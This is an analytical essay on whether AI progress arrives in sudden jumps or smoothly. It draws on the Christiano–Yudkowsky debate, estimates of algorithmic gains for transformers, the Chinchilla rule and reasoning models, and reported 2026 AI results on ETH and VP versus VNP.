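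Better methods existed, but all of them took exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant *c* > 0, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, where *n* is the number of variables. This lower bound doubles each time a fixed number of variables is added.

Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers studied the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its stronger version, SETH, because so many other results followed from them. For example, if ETH were true, nobody could do much better than brute force at finding a group of *k* people in a social network who all know each other. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he had written that the field couldn't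 be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them soon.

Progress before the refutation was extremely slow. *An Improved Exponential-Time Algorithm for k-SAT* (Paturi, Pudlák and colleagues, 2005) analyzed a method that takes about 1.30703^*n* steps on puzzles with at most one solution. In August 2026, the record for such puzzles was 1.30697^*n*, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. Refuting ETH meant getting the base arbitrarily close to 1. At the rate of the previous 21 years, that would have taken roughly 100,000 years.

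OpenAI's model did it in one step. Its method takes about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the number of extra variables needed to double the work rises without limit. The result also refutes SETH, and OpenAI released it with a proof in Lean.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The refutation was therefore an enormous jump on the measure that theorists care about, but it doesn't help anyone solve an actual puzzle faster. Christiano could fairly say that nobody was paying for faster solutions to puzzles that large.

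Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing, had a similar jump in the same month. The time needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as *n* to some power, and theorists have spent decades trying to lower that power. The lowest known power was 2.3755 in 1990. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind got it down to 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. OpenAI's improvement equals about 1,000 years of progress at the average rate from 1990 to that August, on a problem that many talented people had tried to improve.

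### Why so late?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) lasted 27 years, perhaps because the algorithm that refuted it was very hard to find, or perhaps because hardly anyone was looking. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about 2024 on why people believe similar conjectures. One reason it gave was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which it called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence."

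The evidence is even weaker if those people were all trying similar methods. The small improvements since 2005 mostly refined one family of methods. Anyone who believed ETH also had good reason not to spend years looking for an algorithm it ruled out, even though finding one would have made them famous. If so, a large field invested very little in the line of research that mattered.

The proofs that followed suggest that humans could have found the idea. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. They say the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively. Their proof is much closer to the short, overlooked insight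 that Byrnes had in mind than to the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But people find a proof far more easily once they know that the statement is true, so a short proof in November doesn't mean that anyone could easily have found it in 2010.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) cites 92 works, including some related results. In 2024, for example, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that two other conjectures about the difficulty of computation can't both be true. That should have made people a little less confident about such conjectures in general. But it wasn't a slower version of the new algorithm, and it wouldn't have warned a forecaster who was following the 3-SAT record.

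AI models may be particularly good at finding ideas that lie between specialties. Early in October, OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a favorite trick of his, which he had used in a geometry paper, turned up in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart." Mathematicians already had the trick, but apparently nobody who knew it well was working on both problems.

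### Why twice at once?

According to Anthropic's paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. OpenAI's paper is dated October 25. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that both companies announced their results on Monday, October 26. Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent.

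Anthropic and OpenAI did it again four weeks later. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The two proofs gave different bounds, so neither company had simply copied the other's result.

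Merton's two conditions explain this well. The mathematics had been available for years, but the necessary tool, a sufficiently capable AI model, had only just appeared, and two laboratories got it at about the same time. The case supports Christiano on lead time, since neither company was ahead by more than days or weeks, and Yudkowsky on step size, since having several competitors close behind did not make the advance smaller.

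The same pattern has occurred without AI. In the late 1980s, Neil Immerman and Robert Szelepcsényi independently proved a theorem about computers with limited memory. The problem had been open for more than 20 years, and many experts had expected the opposite answer. Fortnow mentions in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that he regularly teaches the theorem in his introductory course.

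But the two laboratories were probably less independent than Immerman and Szelepcsényi, because they had trained their models on much the same papers, by similar methods. OpenAI's earlier release may have encouraged Anthropic to try famous problems in the same area. Companies also choose when to publish, and Anthropic had its algorithm for ten days before the announcements, so the shared date partly reflects one company's reaction to the other.

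Two pairs are also a small part of the record. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow described OpenAI's October 6 release of solutions to 372 open problems, less than 10 percent of those it had given its AI. He wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Nobody knows how many of the 372 another laboratory would have solved within a month, because publishing the solutions ended the competition to find them.

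That release is hard to reconcile with Shulman's assumption that contributions are roughly independent. A field with thousands of researchers got decades of results in one day because the results all depended on the same new tool. This wasn't necessarily a sudden breakthrough in AI, since a model that improves gradually can become able to solve many hard problems at about the same time.

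## How large single advances in AI have been

To find out whether AI advances in jumps, researchers have to measure the AI systems as well as the problems they solve. Improvements to these systems are hard to compare. One idea makes translations read better, another helps a program win more games of Go, and a third keeps a huge network from breaking down during training. Researchers put them on a common scale by working out how much computing power each one replaces.

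### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an idea is the factor by which computing power would have to grow to match the idea's benefit. If developers need 1,000 units of computing power to reach a certain score with the old method and 100 with the new one, the gain is 10. If computing budgets triple every year and nothing else improves, the old method would reach the same score about two years later, so the new one is a discontinuity of about two years.

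Researchers estimate the gain from an advance in two main ways. In an ablation, they train the same model with and without one idea and compare how much computing power each version needs to reach the same performance. This isolates the idea's effect, but large training runs cost too much to repeat, so most ablations use small models. In the second method, researchers collect published results from hundreds of models and fit a curve that relates performance to computing power and date. This can cover large models, but it is much worse at separating the effects of individual ideas.

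A single number can describe the gain from an idea only if the idea helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function *f*(*C*). A model trained by the new method with computing power *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as one trained by the old method with *C*. If the old method stops improving at some point, no amount of computing power lets it match the new one, so the gain has no finite value.

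In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that matching an old result with a tenth of the computing power is more impressive than getting a new result that the old method couldn't reach with ten times as much. Yudkowsky's reason was that methods eventually stop improving, and developers then need new ones before more training will help. A study that only measures how much less computing power new methods need to reproduce old results could miss advances that old methods couldn't reach with more computing power.

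### Ten years ahead in Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a jump. Christiano checked it against a 2013 report by Grace, which showed Go programs improving by about one "stone" a year. A stone is the advantage a weaker player gets from one extra move at the start. Christiano estimated that the first AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of about four years earlier, which played like strong amateurs in 2012. That was roughly in line with the trend. He thought DeepMind pulled far ahead only afterward, as it kept improving the program.

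Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen in hindsight to measure progress in Go in stones because that made it look smooth. He thought the obvious measure was Elo, a rating system in which a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 76 percent of games. Christiano answered that the graph using stones dated from 2014, but he redid the calculation in Elo points.

Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught version that Christiano called AlphaZero, about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of the trend. More powerful hardware during play accounted for at least two of those years, leaving at most nine. Ratings from self-play also tend to exaggerate the gaps between strong players, so Christiano lowered his estimate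 to seven to nine years. He then settled on ten as his best guess, all things considered.

The choice of measure affected the estimate, since his first one, in stones, had been about six years. The Elo figure isn't precise either. A gap of 3,200 points means the weaker program should win about one game in 100 million, so nobody can check the gap by having the two play each other. Researchers have to add up smaller gaps between programs closer in strength, and the errors can accumulate.

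Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to the lack of earlier investment in Go, and also said that AlphaGo just plugged neural networks into existing Go algorithms in almost the most straightforward way. That makes the jump less mysterious, but it also means that a fairly obvious combination yielded years of progress and nobody had made it work before.

Christiano predicted how he and Yudkowsky would argue about cases like this. He would say that the program wasn't far above the trend for neural networks, and Yudkowsky would reply that nobody had been measuring that trend. Christiano would answer that neural networks had been worse than traditional Go programs until about two years earlier, and that a small edge in Go wasn't worth a huge effort. This explanation is reasonable, but it wouldn't have helped a forecaster following the records.

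Grace's report found smooth progress in several areas of computing, including chess and Go. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes her conclusion that improvements "tend to be incremental" and her warning that the areas she studied were probably not representative. Four years after her report, Go programs were about a decade ahead of the trend she had found. A long record of smooth progress in a neglected field is therefore rather weak evidence against a future jump.

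### Checking the transformer's gain

Translation was a more crowded field than Go, so the transformer is a harder case for Christiano. He had been surprised by the gains he read in the original results, which were 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French. He told Yudkowsky that if teams of 10 or 20 people were still getting 100-fold gains as transformative AI approached, the world would be very different from the one he expected. Yudkowsky advised having someone check any surprising claim in a scientific paper.

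*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) lists the compute used to train several translation systems and their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine translation matches a human one. The table below gives the ratio of each older system's training compute to that of a transformer that scored higher. Some of the older systems are ensembles, which combine several separately trained models.

| Older systems | Cost relative to the transformer | Transformer's advantage in BLEU points |
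|---|---|---|
| English to German, best single model | 6 times | 1.3 |
| English to German, ensembles | 23 to 55 times | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| English to French, best single model | 5 times | 1.2 |
| English to French, ensembles | 35 to 52 times | 0.5 to 1.4 |

Christiano's figure for French is within this range, but his figure for German is higher than any of these comparisons. The true gains are larger than the ratios of computing power, because the transformer also translated better. To calculate them, we would have to know what the older methods could have done with more computing power. One German ensemble used eight times as much as the single model it was built from, and scored only 1.2 points higher. The transformer's gain for German was more than 23-fold if researchers had no better way to use the extra computing power, but it may have been much smaller if they could have simply built a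 bigger model.

The French result is also uncertain because the paper's table gives the transformer's score as 41.8, but the text gives it as 41.0, which would put it below two of the ensembles. A reader of the 2021 conversation who worked through the same data calculated speedups ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on what he compared. So Christiano's 100-fold figure is doubtful, but a gain of at least about fivefold seems secure.

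The transformer also had clear predecessors. The older design for handling text was the LSTM, a network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory. By 2017, researchers had already improved LSTMs with attention, a method that lets a network give more weight to the most relevant words. Christiano described the transformer's history as taking "the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention." On this account, the idea behind the transformer first appeared in a weaker form, but the step from there to the transformer was still large.

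### Proteins and video games

Nobody in the 2021 conversations had a figure for AlphaFold 2's compute-equivalent gain. Christiano guessed that it was, if anything, bigger than the transformer's, and he counted AlphaFold 2 as weak evidence against his view.

EfficientZero was a smaller advance. In November 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that this program could apparently learn Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, and he thought this might falsify Christiano's view. The program's average score was 2.7 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky agreed that this was little indication of its efficiency, and asked how much more play the older programs would have needed to match it. Gwern guessed that a version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as much.

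Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher. But he guessed that MuZero had brought a twofold gain over the previous year's best, which had itself brought a fourfold gain, so another fourfold gain wasn't shocking. A small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record on this task. Its program was better at predicting what would happen next in a game, and EfficientZero largely combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's way of searching for good moves. The combination needed less playing time but more computing power, so its gain isn't strictly compute-equivalent.

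Christiano said he would have given a new team only a 10 to 20 percent chance of such big progress if DeepMind had already tried equally hard to get AI to learn Atari games quickly and failed. Yudkowsky replied that the research leading to AGI might be just as neglected. Christiano thought that anything close to transformative AI would attract at least a thousand times as much effort as the Atari task. He said he would be really surprised if the same paper turned out to be crucial for robotics, where much larger teams were already at work. Robotics is therefore a useful test of whether an idea from a neglected area can suddenly outperform the work of a crowded field.

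### The overall trend

A few famous cases can't show how much of AI's progress comes from big ideas, because people choose them for being big. Hernandez and Brown measured the combined effect of all improvements in image recognition. They found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times less computing power to match AlexNet than its creators had used in 2012, a halving about every 15 months.

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They started from a standard formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word:

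loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make *N* and *D* effectively larger by a fixed percentage every year. If newer models predict text better than their size and training data can explain, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Actual computing power grew about a million-fold over the same period and probably contributed more to performance. The researchers warn that they didn't directly observe the 22,000-fold gain in their data.

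They also compared 103 transformers with 127 other models, and their best estimate of the transformer's gain is 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At their more exact halving time of 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress, and a 45.7-fold gain equals less than four. The transformer would be too small an advance to count as a discontinuity by the standards AI Impacts used for ships and bridges, partly because the field was moving so fast.

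Ho and colleagues' formula assumes a steady rate of progress, so the eight-month halving doesn't show that AI progress is smooth, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. They also tested whether the rate changed after the start of any one year between 2016 and 2020. The estimated pace was much faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but usually only slightly faster after the other dates. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and said their data could easily have missed a weaker one.

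The rate itself is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates for training language models range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author, who worked on Ho and colleagues' study, admits that the study assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

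### A few ideas or many?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas had produced the gain. They first trained small transformers with and without various improvements, such as better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network during training) and better ways of representing word order. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gave an expected improvement of 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Many improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying their separate gains exaggerates progress.

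They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and measured how quickly each improved with more computing power. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word. According to their fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 31,000 times as much computing power to halve the rest, while a transformer would need about 1,700 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore slightly more than doubles each time developers use ten times as much computing power to train it.

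Extending these curves to a typical notable model of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since LSTMs. The switch to early transformers accounts for 352-fold, a better rule for choosing model size for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the progress they could explain, and the transformer and the model-size rule together account for 88 percent.

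This is a serious problem for Shulman's averaging argument, which assumes that no single idea accounts for much of the total. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress looked smooth mainly because developers kept buying more computing power, which steadily increased the benefit of an idea they already had. They conclude that progress was more "punctuated" than the smooth trends suggest.

But the result depends on a long extrapolation. The researchers trained their LSTMs with fewer than about 10^17 arithmetic operations and extended the curve to 1.3 × 10^22, more than 100,000 times as many. If the difference in slope between the two designs is 25 percent larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 operations. The researchers also may not have found the best settings for large LSTMs, which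 few people have studied. The transformer and the sizing rule still account for most of the gain across these tests, but the exact share isn't reliable.

Estimates of the gain from the transformer alone also differ. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computing power, while Ho and colleagues put it at 7.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues, but this seems to be a mistake. Ho and colleagues do quote a 61-fold gain from Hernandez and Brown, but that figure compares the transformer with a translation system from 2014, so it also includes three years of other improvements.

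Better training data may matter more than any of these designs. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. When training used 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

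The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers were searching the whole web and training separate models to predict which pages would be useful. People can make and test many such improvements one at a time, which fits Christiano and Shulman's picture better than a single great insight would.

Patel and Han's results have limits too. They started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison excludes the biggest change in Gundlach and colleagues' study. They used fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and they suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones. The two kinds of gain also overlap, so their combined estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold from multiplying 12 by 3.7.

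They also argue that new model designs mattered mainly because they made it possible to train with more computing power. Without them, large training runs would have become unstable or run out of memory. Removing such a design from a small model has little measured effect. So the evidence that progress came from many modest improvements is mostly from small models, while the evidence that a few ideas dominated depends on extrapolating to large ones.

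### Gains that grow with scale

The rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text is the clearest example of an idea that looks worthless at small scale and becomes valuable later. With a fixed amount of computing power, developers can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computing power for bigger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and text by about the same proportion, and used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla.

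Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule. The table gives the formula's results for training runs of different sizes.

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

A laboratory that tested Kaplan's rule and the newer rule with 10^19 operations would have found no difference between them. At 10^24 operations, it would have needed 18 times as much computing power under Kaplan's rule to match the newer rule's result. The formula behind these figures assumes that developers would have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and it may give figures that are too high for very large models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the newer rule gave only a two- to fourfold gain at the largest scales in use at the time of their study.

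Transformers may have had little or no advantage at the very smallest scales, where Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient. But "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, already showed it well ahead in translation. Its usefulness was clear from the start, though few people could have known from those first results how large its advantage would become.

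Christiano can point out that this process is gradual. The new method starts with a modest advantage, which grows over several years as developers invest more. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that people corrected Kaplan's mistake fairly soon after it began to matter. Finding it earlier would have taken a series of very expensive training runs and brought little benefit. Ideas that only work at large scale are also harder for a small, obscure group to find or use, so they are unlikely to come from the kind of neglected research area that worries Yudkowsky.

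Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2021. He asked what Christiano would think if a new idea worked only slightly better when first demonstrated, but a couple of years later gave the same benefit as 4 or 10 times as much computing power. He suspected that Christiano would see this as gradual progress, while it would make little difference to his own view. This pattern makes large advances harder to foresee, because an outsider who sees a 1.2-fold gain can't easily tell whether it will stay at 1.2 or grow to 18. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas could make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers might discard them after the first test.

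The gain could also arrive all at once if the computing power already exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough computing power to use them. The paper uses this model to argue that even AI systems that automate AI research couldn't produce unlimited progress without more computing power. But the model also implies that a company with plenty of spare computing power could benefit from a better algorithm immediately.

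If researchers had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and only then discovered the transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that computing efficiency would have risen 352-fold at once instead of over six years. They estimate that computing budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the jump would have equaled roughly four years of that growth. That is large for a crowded field, but well short of the jumps in shipbuilding and telegraphy, which equaled a century of progress. Developers might also have bought far less computing power if LSTMs were all they could run.

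A commenter on the 2021 conversations argued that LSTMs had stopped benefiting from extra size at about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and that the field would have stalled without transformers. Christiano answered that we can't know what other researchers would have invented, especially since attention was already popular.

He agreed that such a delay could in principle produce a sudden takeoff. He would expect one if the usual methods stopped improving at 10^25 operations while researchers had enough computing power for 10^30, and a new method then gave more than a tenfold gain. But he thought people would normally notice the problem near the scale they were already working at. The risk of a sudden takeoff therefore depends largely on how much computing power is already available when someone finds a new method.

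### Have single ideas become smaller?

Christiano expected single advances to shrink as the field grew. The published estimates fit this fairly well:

| Idea | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 7.2-fold (Ho and colleagues), or about 77-fold at 2017 scale (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| Chinchilla rule, 2022 | 2- to 4-fold |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each word | About 2-fold |
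| Most other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested | Under 2-fold |

In pretraining, no advance on this list after the transformer clearly exceeds the fourfold gain that Christiano said would soon be very surprising. He thought AlexNet was a bigger advance than the transformer, which would mean that single advances have been shrinking for longer, but he gave no measurement. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, guesses that all improvements to the basic learning algorithm between 2018 and early 2026, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, together gave about a 10-fold gain.

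But one very large idea followed by several small ones is weak evidence of a trend. If ideas as big as the transformer appear at a steady average rate of one a decade, there is about a 55 percent chance of seeing none in any given six years. Gundlach and colleagues' study stops in 2023, six years after the transformer, and leaves out reasoning models. The benefits of newer ideas have also had less time to grow with scale. In 2025, Millidge thought big laboratories were again adopting larger changes to their models than they had between 2022 and 2024.

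Laboratories may also have found large gains that they haven't published. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, many of them about 1.2-fold, some about 2-fold, and "every once in a while" one of about 10-fold. If so, gains as large as the one Ho and colleagues estimate for the transformer still appear in a field that spends billions of dollars. Amodei also guessed that the total gain was about 4-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-fold gain equals about 20 months of progress.

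Byrnes doubts that total, because 4-fold a year would mean about 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the larger set may at first work together less efficiently, so engineers have to restore the original efficiency. Amodei might count that restoration as a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider would see only that the company has more chips. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more than he does about training large models, but outsiders can't check Amodei's figures.

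The total cost of reproducing an old model gives a rough check. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from using the hardware more efficiently, and 8-fold from better data. These numbers illustrate how several moderate improvements, none of them a breakthrough, can multiply into a large total. They don't prove that his account is right, because he chose them to show that it could fit.

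Small improvements don't necessarily favor a gradual takeoff, either. Byrnes thinks developers got close to the best possible transformer fairly quickly, and he expects the same to happen with his brain-like paradigm. In that case, its inventors wouldn't need years of refinement to make it powerful. This is his reply to the argument that language models took many years of research after someone found their core idea.

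He doesn't consider the comparison very strong evidence, and it leaves out much of what made language models useful. Developers still had to collect better data, handle longer texts, and keep very large training runs stable. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need little data and computing power, so its inventors could skip most of that work. If he is wrong about either, they would probably face many of the same delays.

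## What happened at the frontier from 2024 to 2026

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a long chain of thought before it answers. In the chain of thought, o1 breaks a problem into steps, corrects its mistakes, and tries something else when an approach fails. Earlier models usually started writing their answer right away. Other leading laboratories soon released similar models. Reasoning models were the first new paradigm to reach the frontier after Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate, and the field already had ample funding and many competitors, so they are the best test so far of whether heavy investment keeps a new paradigm from arriving as a surprise jump.

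### How large a step o1 was

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 and its early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, the company's previous main model.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong high school students | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% |
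| MATH, competition problems | 60% | 86% | 95% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 88% | 92% | 91% |

In another part of the announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 percent, which hardly changes the comparison.

GPT-4o couldn't have closed the gap just by making more attempts. When OpenAI had it answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9 to 13 percent. But o1's gains over GPT-4o were uneven. The score on MMLU, where GPT-4o already did well, barely changed, and in blind comparisons people didn't prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's on some language tasks.

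Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts these gains into computing power. It fits an S-shaped curve to show how the scores of OpenAI's models rise with pretraining computing power. From that curve, it estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining computing power to match o1 on GPQA. Across several tests and pairs of models, the equivalent increase was around 10-fold, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the computing power used to train the model.

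A 10-fold gain is larger than the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer. On its face, it counts against Christiano, who said in 2021 that a fourfold gain within a few years would be very surprising.

But part of the gain comes from thinking longer about each question, which uses more computing power every time someone uses the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, writes 10 to 20 times as much text when it uses extended thinking. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, each would be about 3.2-fold, and neither would be very surprising by Christiano's standard. This split is somewhat artificial, though, because longer thinking helps a lot only in a model trained to use it.

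Epoch AI also cautions that the researchers had few models to work with, had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements made in the same period. The gain varied by task. About a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no benefit, and reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where someone had taken a photo.

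This step's 10-fold gain equals slightly less than one year of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that computing budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues' halving time implies that better algorithms added about 2.7-fold a year. Multiplied together, these come to about 11-fold a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, gives a second estimate. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data, the best model before o1 scored 130.0. OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, on the same day as o1-preview, and it scored 136.6. The trend for models without reasoning rises by about 6 points a year and stood at 132.6 that day, so o1-mini was about eight months ahead of that trend.

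However, Epoch AI fitted that trend partly to models released after o1. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the frontier rose by only 3.8 points, or 3 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached o1-mini's score about two years later than it did. This estimate is uncertain because the 90 percent interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier rate could have been anything from zero to about 7 points a year. Even a two-year jump is far smaller than the ten-year jump AI Impacts required for a moderate discontinuity.

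Models without reasoning training were also close behind. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model of this kind, was released in February 2025 and scored 137.6, passing o1-mini five and a half months after o1-mini came out. But no model that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning ever matched the full version of o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024.

### How long OpenAI stayed ahead

The table uses Epoch AI's release dates and scores, with 90 percent intervals.

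| Model | Laboratory | Release date | Months after o1-preview | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 0 | 135.8 (132.2 to 139.3) |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 17, 2024 | 3.2 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 4.3 | 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google DeepMind | January 21, 2025 | 4.3 | 136.2 (131.1 to 139.1) |
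| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 5.4 | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 31, 2025 | 6.6 | 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 28, 2025 | 7.5 | 139.6 (135.4 to 141.3) |

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, passed OpenAI's o1-preview a little over four months after its release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the full o1 after about three and a half months. DeepSeek and Alibaba had already let people try weaker previews in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1-preview.

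OpenAI had told everyone that the approach worked, so these rivals weren't discovering it independently. But OpenAI made copying harder by hiding the model's raw chain of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Several laboratories still caught up within months, which suggests that they were already working on something similar or that the idea was fairly easy to reproduce. OpenAI also had the method to itself for some time before September, so its real lead was longer than the public dates show.

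Outsiders could have foreseen the techniques more easily than the size of the gain. In a forum discussion on the day of the release, Jason Rute called the approach "very reminiscent" of methods that already worked for proving theorems (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*).

A defender of the continuity argument would say that the lead was short, the ingredients were familiar, and a year or so of progress is not a very big surprise. A skeptic would answer that one laboratory had found an idea perhaps as valuable as the transformer while thousands of well-paid people were looking for one. The skeptic could add that Christiano had bet that people would start using a new method while it was still slightly worse than the old one. But the first public reasoning models were already far ahead in mathematics, although OpenAI presumably had weaker ones before that.

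The case fits Christiano's view of lead times well, but fits his view of step sizes less well. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's views, because they mainly worry about a deeper insight that comes later.

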